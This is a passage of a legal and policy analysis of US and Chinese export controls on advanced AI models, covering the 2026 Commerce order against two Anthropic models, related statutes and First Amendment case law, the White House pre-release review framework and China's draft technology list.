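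| Interim final rule | Can be immediate on filing, after BIS drafts it | Public, with comments afterwards | Every exporter the rule covers | Until BIS amends or rescinds it |
| Proposed rule with comment | Only after comments and a final rule | Public from the start | Every exporter the final rule covers | Until BIS amends or rescinds it |

A letter is faster than a rule mainly because it takes so little preparation. An interim final rule can take effect just as quickly once BIS has written it. On June 12, officials were responding to a report that Amazon had brought to the White House the day before, and only a letter could realistically have restricted the models that evening. This advantage shrinks over the following weeks, as BIS gains time to write a rule. In 2022, BIS replaced its letters to Nvidia and AMD with a general rule within two months.

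Under the June order, the two models were offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Commerce could have kept the requirement in force much longer, since the letter had no expiry date. A 0Y521 classification published the same day would have lapsed in June 2027 unless BIS publicly extended it.

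## Other statutes, the courts and the First Amendment

Neither provision in Lutnick's letter clearly supports a ban on all foreign users, partly because BIS has never defined the use of a hosted model as an export. The government might have avoided that problem by relying on its emergency economic powers, an executive order on technology supply chains, or the arms-export rules, but each of these has its own gaps.

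### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for many US economic sanctions. To use it, the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes largely from abroad. The U.S. Code section *Presidential authorities* then allows the President to regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest.

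IEEPA suits hosted models better than the EAR do, because the government would not have to show that anything had left a U.S. server. A Canadian who pays for a subscription arguably has a property interest in it, whether they live in Toronto or Seattle. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions, which rest on IEEPA, already cover some cloud-based services.

IEEPA's process is also more public. The President must consult Congress beforehand whenever possible, report immediately on the threat and the countries affected, and report again every six months. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. To restrict the two models under IEEPA on the evening of June 12, officials would have needed a new emergency declaration or an existing one that applied.

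### The exception for informational materials

The bigger obstacle is the Berman Amendment, an exception that bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate "directly or indirectly" the import or export of "information or informational materials", whether commercial or not. Congress added the exception in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 Congress added compact disks to the list of examples and extended the exception to every "format or medium of transmission".

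A model that sends an explanation of a Canadian tax rule to Toronto is exporting what looks like information. The Harvard Law Review essay considers both Fable and its answers arguably protected. The government could point to a Treasury regulation that denies that protection to materials "not fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. A model writes its answers on request, so almost none of them would qualify for protection under that regulation.

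One court has already refused to rely on that regulation. In 2020 Commerce used IEEPA to forbid American companies to distribute the video app TikTok or host its data. The government argued that it was regulating only transactions between businesses, but in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the prohibitions. According to the government's own decision documents, the goals were to stop Americans' data from reaching China and Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. Since both goals concerned information, Nichols concluded that the government was probably regulating information indirectly. He faulted the Treasury regulation for allowing any restrictions on certain services, such as marketing, even if officials were using those restrictions to control information.

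Five weeks earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had blocked the same prohibitions in a suit by TikTok users. According to ASIL Insights (2021), Judge Wendy Beetlestone focused on how the order would have stopped Americans from exchanging material on the app.

A ban on Fable 5 would probably fail Beetlestone's test, because cutting off a language model stops all of its answers. Under Nichols's test, the outcome would depend on how officials described their purpose. A ban meant to keep attack code from foreign intelligence services would target information, but if officials wanted to deny those services a hacking tool, they could call the loss of other answers, such as tax advice, incidental. Nichols discussed *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld travel limits that kept a businessman from going to Cuba to import posters. The government's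 aim was to deprive Cuba of hard currency, and the effect on the posters was incidental.

IEEPA also exempts personal communications that involve no "transfer of anything of value". This exception helped TikTok because most of the app's users do not pay one another for messages. It would help the provider of a hosted model less, because customers pay the provider for the answers.

The Berman Amendment does not protect exports that are "otherwise controlled" under two sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed both sections in 2018 but left the references to them in IEEPA. A court might treat ECRA as their replacement, and the government could then restrict answers that contain controlled technology. But the government would first have to prove that export law controls those answers, and it turned to IEEPA because that is difficult to prove.

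### Executive Order 13873 and the arms-export rules

In May 2019, President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 under IEEPA, declaring an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. That description fits the worry about Mythos, which can find unknown flaws in American software. But as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the order was designed to keep risky foreign technology out of the United States, not to keep American technology in. It also asks agencies to determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries, and Canada and Iceland would not plausibly be among them. Because the order draws its authority from IEEPA, the Berman Amendment limits it too.

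The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) don't have that limit, because they rest on the Arms Export Control Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that under this law the President controls exports of "defense articles and defense services" by putting them on the US Munitions List. The State Department runs the list. Because the law covers services, the government could argue that it applies to a hosted model whose weights never leave the country.

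The main difficulty is that a model, or what it does for foreign users, would have to be on the State Department's munitions list. The government has listed software before, including encryption programs. But listing Fable 5 would treat as a weapon a product that people use for tax questions and homework. When the government moved many firearms from the State Department's list to Commerce's in 2020, the State Department kept those that were inherently military or gave the United States a military or intelligence advantage. By that standard, the case for listing Mythos 5, or the hacking functions of either model, is reasonable. The case for listing Fable 5 as a whole is much weaker, unless its safeguards fail completely.

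### What a court can review

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA requires agencies to follow certain procedures and lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. Judge Nichols relied on the APA when he blocked the TikTok prohibitions.

The U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure* exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review, with two narrow exceptions. The previous export statute had a similar exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, concluded that the earlier exemption made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". An appendix to a National Academies report on that earlier statute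 argued for more judicial review, on the grounds that courts could answer ordinary legal questions without interfering in foreign policy.

Congress did not exempt ECRA from the Constitution or allow Commerce to exceed the powers in the statute. A company can therefore still argue that an order violates its constitutional rights or that Commerce had no authority to issue it. Without the APA, courts generally require a clear violation for the second kind of claim, so a merely better reading of the statute may not be enough. These limits affect the main objections to the June letter differently:

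| Objection | Possible claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick gave no facts to show an "unacceptable risk" | The decision was arbitrary | ECRA excludes this kind of review |
| The public had no chance to comment | Commerce ignored the comment period in section 4817 of ECRA, which applies even without the APA | Commerce can argue that comments may come later |
| Agencies had not identified the technology | Commerce exceeded section 4817 | Commerce could rely on section 744.22(b) of the EAR instead |
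| Using a hosted model is not an export | Commerce exceeded its power over exports | ECRA may allow a broader definition than the EAR contain |
| The order suppressed speech | Commerce violated the First Amendment | The court would have to decide what the speech is and who is speaking |

Mark and Scher also raise the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. They think federal licensing of AI models would therefore require new legislation. Anthropic could have argued that a power to withdraw hosted software from every foreign user is just as important, and that Congress never mentioned it in ECRA. Commerce would have replied that Congress deliberately gave it broad discretion over national security exports.

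### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose company, which makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23, eleven days after Lutnick's letter. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), its developers included Canadians working from Canada who could not do their jobs without the models. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that a company cannot regain ground it loses to competitors during a suspension.

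Legion asked the court to set the order aside and to block its enforcement while the case continued. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded the limits of ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Anthropic was not a party. When The Next Web asked for comment, Anthropic referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. A developer negotiating with the government has good reasons to leave a lawsuit to its customers.

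The ECRA claim was probably the strongest. The exemption in ECRA is a serious obstacle to an APA claim. The IEEPA argument has a different weakness, because the Berman Amendment limits only the powers that IEEPA grants, and Lutnick had not cited IEEPA. On the ECRA claim, Legion was well placed to raise the basic question about hosted models because its developers were in Canada. The deemed-export rule was therefore irrelevant to them, and the government would have had to show that something controlled had crossed the border.

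Customers have won such cases before. In September 2020, WeChat users obtained a nationwide injunction against a Commerce Department ban on the Chinese messaging app, according to O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat*. The judge found that they had raised "serious questions" under the First Amendment. Legion might also have shown more easily than most American customers that the order had harmed it. Most Americans lost access to the models because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, but the letter directly barred Legion's Canadian developers.

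The court never ruled on Legion's claims, because Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped its case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

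Legion might have struggled to continue anyway, because courts usually dismiss a challenge to a rule that no longer applies. They make an exception when a defendant stops only because someone has sued. In 2023, a court in Texas refused to apply the exception to a State Department rule on gun files, which the department had changed ten months before the plaintiffs added it to the suit. The judge also thought that final rules from several agencies would be hard to reverse. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick acted after it sued and had said Commerce might reimpose the restrictions, which would take only another letter. Even so, the order lasted 18 days, which gave a court little time to decide whether it was lawful.

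### The source-code cases

The longest-running constitutional argument in export control is that software is speech. In the 1990s, the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an arms-export license to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, in a paper and as source code. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, he argued that the requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before anyone has spoken. The trial court agreed that source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him in 1999, though its decision is not binding precedent. According to Mark and Scher, the panel declined to extend speech protection to object code, which gives instructions to a machine and does not communicate with people. Bernstein's case concerned source code, so the panel did not need to settle that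 question.

The law professor Peter Junger brought a similar case over encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. Under *Junger*, the government can therefore restrict protected code if the danger from running it is serious enough.

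Courts have since upheld many such restrictions. In 2008, for example, an Arizona court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. The engineer had argued that code is speech. Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the government's interest in controlling what software does persuades judges more than the idea that software falls outside the First Amendment.

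The litigation over printable guns is closer to the problem of open-weight models. In 2012 the company Defense Distributed posted files online that let people make working plastic firearms with a 3D printer. The State Department warned the company in May 2013 that it might have exported technical data without a license, and the company took the files down. It also asked the department to rule on whether the ITAR covered them, and sued in May 2015. The department ultimately decided that the ITAR covered some of the files but not others. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023) recounts what followed:

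- The trial court refused to block the restrictions while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal.
- In 2018 the State Department settled and approved the files for release.
- In January 2020 the government issued rules moving the files from the State Department's list to Commerce's. Another lawsuit delayed the transfer until 2021.
- In March 2023 the court dismissed the company's later claims against the State Department, mainly because the department no longer regulated the files.

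After a decade of disputes, these suits had produced no final ruling on whether the government may require a license to post a file that a machine can turn into a weapon. The company lost its request for immediate relief, which suggests that judges may leave a restriction in place while they consider the speech claim. That delay could matter more than the eventual decision to an AI developer who wants to publish a model's weights, because a model may be out of date within months.

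### Whether weights are speech

Programmers can read source code, discuss it and correct one another's mistakes, but nobody can learn what a model does by reading its weights, which can run to a trillion numbers. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights therefore work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher also compare weights to object code, though they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write and discuss those. On this view, a developer would have a stronger speech claim if the export rules stopped it from publishing its training code than if they stopped it from publishing the finished model.

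Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the government may regulate weights because of the dangerous abilities they provide, and that if courts have allowed such restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive, they should also allow them on weights.

Another article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Mark and Scher acknowledge a version of this point, that a language model's functional and expressive parts are hard to separate because its function is to produce language. In a skyscraper, by contrast, the elevator shafts work the same way whatever the facade looks like.

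The comparison with object code seems better for most purposes, though imperfect. The weights store many choices the developer made about how a model should answer. But a rule against sending the weights to a foreign intelligence service has nothing to do with those choices and would apply whatever they were. The speech claim would be stronger if officials restricted a model because they disliked its political answers.

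### Speech and the use of hosted models

Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the June order raised a different speech question, whether the First Amendment protects the model's answers. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that it does, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails. Salib argues more narrowly that the answers are not themselves protected speech, since a model is not a speaker with rights. In his view, the First Amendment still protects listening and the tools people use for speech, but less strongly. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create.

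Under all three views someone has a possible First Amendment claim, but the accountant in Toronto probably does not, since people outside US jurisdiction generally cannot rely on the amendment. The accountant could raise a claim after moving to Seattle. Anthropic could claim a right to speak to foreign customers, much as Bernstein claimed a right to publish code that foreigners might read. Americans could claim a right to receive answers, but the government would reply that the letter left them free to use both models. Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei that taking the models down was "the point" would weaken that reply.

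The result would also depend on how the government wrote the restriction. If a rule singles out speech for its subject, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to restrict no more speech than necessary. If a rule does not depend on content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest.

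Export law best supports requiring a license for particular model answers, such as code that exploits an undiscovered software flaw. But such a rule depends on what the answer says, so a court may well apply strict scrutiny. A ban on all use by foreigners would apply regardless of content and might face a less demanding test, but it would suppress a great deal of harmless speech and has a weaker basis in export law.

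The narrower rule could still survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups, even about peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. The government could make a similar case for denying hacking help to named military-intelligence services. *Holder* would be much less useful in defending a ban that also covers ordinary foreigners.

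### The safeguards for licensing schemes

A license requirement raises a special concern if the licensed activity is speech, because an official can silence someone just by refusing or delaying. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made cinemas submit films to a censorship board before showing them. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts require under *Freedman* and related cases. The June order lacked all of them:

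| Safeguard | What Anthropic faced in June |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion, with no published test |
| A prompt decision | No expiry date for the order, and up to three levels of interagency committee if departments disagreed about a license |
| Access to judicial review | An exemption from most of the APA |
| The burden of proof on the government | A presumption that officials would deny the license |

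These gaps would make the order unconstitutional only if it restricted protected speech. Even then, a content-neutral licensing scheme that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech does not need all the *Freedman* procedures.

It is unclear whether model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections now. Mark and Scher, who support licensing dangerous models, give similar advice because lawmakers who assume that models have little protection may lose the whole system if a court later disagrees.

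The argument is persuasive partly because most of these protections would be useful even if weights are not speech. Clear standards tell developers what to test for, and deadlines keep officials from banning a model by doing nothing. Courts could also review decisions without exposing secrets. IEEPA already allows the government to show classified evidence to a judge privately, and Congress could allow the same in export cases.

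Putting the burden of proof on the government would have greater drawbacks. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and tests of dangerous abilities take time. If officials had to prove the danger by a short deadline, a developer could win by withholding information or by releasing a model too complicated to assess in time. Congress could reduce this risk by starting the review period only after the developer has provided the model and its test results. The government would still have to justify a refusal, but it would have the evidence to do so.

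## Government review of models before release

Officials can ask a developer to delay a release without having the legal authority they would need to forbid it. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies at the administration's request. The limit kept out Americans as well as foreigners, which an export control could not lawfully have done.

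At the time, the administration was setting up a standing arrangement for such reviews under an executive order President Trump had signed on June 2. Officials finished the arrangement by August and have refused to publish it. Critics call it a licensing system, while the administration says participation is voluntary.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about protecting American computer systems from hackers, but Section 3 concerns frontier models. The order gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. Agencies share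 their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

The test covers only hacking. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at finding software flaws would not qualify.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer that takes part can:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
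- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early.

Under the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The text doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public does. Suppose a developer gives officials a covered model on March 1 and its partners receive it on March 31. If the partners then use it for another month before it is released publicly, the public has to wait until the end of April. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the government's review, according to the IAPP.

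Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major models before and after release, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The main change for these two companies was that officials would help choose the first customers.

Section 3 gives officials no power to stop a release, whatever they find during the review. Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, this limit applies only to what agencies do under Section 3. Section 5 preserves their powers under other laws, including Commerce's under ECRA, so Lutnick's letter ten days later did not breach the order. Under Section 5, developers also cannot sue to enforce the order's assurance about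 licensing.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers cannot refuse the label, even though they can refuse to hand over a model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The label creates no legal duty, but an NSA finding about a model's hacking abilities would be useful evidence if Commerce later wanted to show that the model posed an "unacceptable risk" under the export rules.

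The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary review may miss dangerous models. Developers might refuse to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

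OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. The company knew it might have to release the model in stages, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The preview began on June 26 and included all three versions of the model: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level in its own safety policy.

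These results gave officials a reason to look closely at Sol. The case for restricting Terra was weaker, because OpenAI described its performance as comparable to GPT-5.5, which was already public. Still, OpenAI reported that all three versions did much better on a second hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. OpenAI wrote only that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which would still let the company choose its own customers. Axios reported that the government had approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that customers first had to be cleared. Government records later described in a lawsuit support the claim that approval was required, since they include emails telling AI companies which partners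 officials had cleared.

OpenAI complied but objected to the process. It did not want this kind of government access to become "the long-term default", arguing that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company described its cooperation as a short-term step toward a broad release and a "repeatable process" for later models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" when he announced it and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day.

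The limit lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 after saying the government had given it the go-ahead. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | An is-informed letter with legal force | A request |
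| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Whom the restriction excluded | All foreign persons, though Anthropic then cut off everyone | Everyone except about 20 companies |
| Time until the public had access | 18 days | 13 days |
| Stated penalty for not complying | Criminal and civil penalties | None known |

Under the June letter, a software company in Ohio could still use Fable 5, but it could use GPT-5.6 during the preview only if it was on the approved list. Officials also did not have to show that using a hosted model counts as an export.

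### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had agreed to the preview before the framework existed. On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not describe its contents or say when it would start. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

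The next day, officials showed the framework to a group of companies that also included Microsoft, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory.

Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these terms in August:

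- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments. Employees' access is limited, and detailed logs record who uses the models.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.

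Exempting open-weight models is odd if the aim is to catch dangers early, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models to the review.

The definition also does little to help companies decide whether to come forward. In September, one source summarized it to Axios as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how to contact the government and who would examine the models. The largest companies can ask officials they already know. Industry sources told Semafor they were concerned that companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

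The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that officials are applying the framework in secret under "unknown legal authorities". Later that month the parties agreed on a narrower request, but on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

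- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft executive order dated May 24, which the government cited as its record on the legal authority for the framework.
- Twenty-eight emails and letters to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, which identify partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The last group shows that officials were still clearing partners ten weeks after GPT-5.6 was released to the public. The government withheld these names because they came from confidential customer lists. That is a reasonable ground for protecting customers, but it doesn't justify hiding the criteria officials used to choose among them.

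The government withheld the framework itself partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. In August a White House official had implied that the text was unclassified, telling Axios that this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it. Officials may have classified some of it since then, or the August remark may have been careless. Officials also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Gizmodo.

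The most important open question for US allies, raised in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. The executive order does not require trusted partners to be American, but in August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

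The UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its launch, and export rules probably would not stop it from testing other hosted models before release. The framework could still prevent such tests if it requires participants to share covered models only with approved partners. Britain's access would then depend on an agreement between an American company and the White House that British officials may not have seen.

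The administration has since obtained other voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors might eventually give officials better evidence about models, but none of these deadlines determines who may use them.

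### Whether the review amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that government review amounts to licensing. He argues that officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, companies agree because they saw what happened to Anthropic, so the June export order is an "implicit threat" behind every later request. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries most that a president could use secret approvals to favor political allies or a company the president's family has invested in.

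Critics with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Before the Anthropic order, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's executive order relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, participation may become nearly mandatory because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

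The administration responds that no law requires a developer to submit a model or wait for approval. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

That denial is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 preview, in which officials cleared individual customers. But a licensing system also needs a penalty for going ahead without permission, and nobody has shown that OpenAI faced one. The timing supports Conner's inference, since officials made their request while the order against Anthropic was still in force. Kessler's testimony to Congress in July, that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread, further supports that inference.

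OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. It had started showing GPT-5.6 to the government before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and it had its own concerns about hackers misusing the model. The threat of an export order may therefore better explain why OpenAI accepted such strict limits than why it cooperated at all.

Anthropic's other dispute with the government is weaker evidence because it concerned military uses of the company's models, not a refusal to submit one for review. On August 28 a federal judge ruled that the administration had acted unlawfully against Anthropic, including by designating it a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Still, other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing this administration would harm them, even if they later won in court.

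The most direct test would be for a developer to decline the review and release a covered model anyway. If officials did nothing, the administration's description would be accurate. An export order from Commerce would support the critics if it were based mainly on the refusal, but it would support the administration if it were based on evidence of a specific danger that would also have led Commerce to restrict a cooperative company's model. However, a company with billions of dollars in revenue at stake has little reason to try this, and if the threat of an order is effective, there will be no refusals to observe.

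Internal records are therefore more likely to settle the question. Messages from before June 26 might show whether anyone mentioned export controls to OpenAI, or whether BIS had drafted a letter about GPT-5.6. The seven-page framework might show whether a developer may release its model after 30 days if officials still object. Comparing the emails about trusted partners with the companies' original requests could show how often officials rejected a customer and whether any company served a rejected customer anyway.

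## China's draft controls and their published thresholds

While the White House kept its review framework secret, China published criteria for deciding which AI models need an export license. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's list of export-controlled technology. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

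Before the draft came out, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reported that officials had been discussing export controls privately since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The draft falls between these extremes. It would require licenses for some transfers of the most advanced models but still let foreigners use them online.

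The commerce ministry explained the draft in a question-and-answer statement, which the Chinese news site Ifeng reprinted as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Outside observers connected it to trade relations with the United States. The two governments had recently agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions.

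### The draft list and the registration duty

The proposed bans and license requirements are not yet in force. The ministries accepted comments on the proposed list until November 15 and will publish a final version, but they do not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

A separate registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list takes effect. A company must register on the commerce ministry's online platform before it exports any technology on the draft list. It has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, and the duty includes exports that were already under way. According to the ministry's statement, a company must register when:

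- It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses technology located in China for use abroad.
- The owner or actual controller of technology located in China becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry expressly requires registration in some other situation.

Under the third condition, a foreign company that buys a Chinese AI developer could trigger the duty even if it moved no files out of China. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted by China Money Network, said the requirement could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. The first three conditions do not mention foreign engineers who see controlled technology while working in China, the kind of case the US deemed-export rule addresses, but the fourth would let the ministry add it.

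On October 22 an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had completed registration. The registration covered releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The account was responding to speculation that China was about to block AI exports, so it had a reason to choose encouraging examples. Still, both companies finished within six days, which suggests registration is not much of an obstacle for a well-known developer.

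Registering seems to mean notifying the government, not asking its permission. The ministry said it wanted to gauge demand for exporting these technologies and guard against possible risks. A company could therefore apparently still export a technology that China plans to ban, if it registers first and the export is otherwise legal. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered quickly, but that is weak evidence of how officials will treat later license applications.

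### Prohibited and restricted technology

China's existing catalogue has two parts. The first lists technologies that companies may not export, and the much longer second part lists technologies whose export is restricted, according to the introduction to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation by Georgetown University's CSET. Exporters need a license for the restricted technologies, according to Zhong's *New Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export published* (2025). Companies can freely export technologies that are in neither part, but they have to register the contracts, according to a ministry statement translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025).

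Across all three fields, the draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part. The table shows the entries most relevant to frontier models. The descriptions of the two prohibited entries on large models and agents come from Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
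| Large models that provide services after training on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical information infrastructure, defense or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
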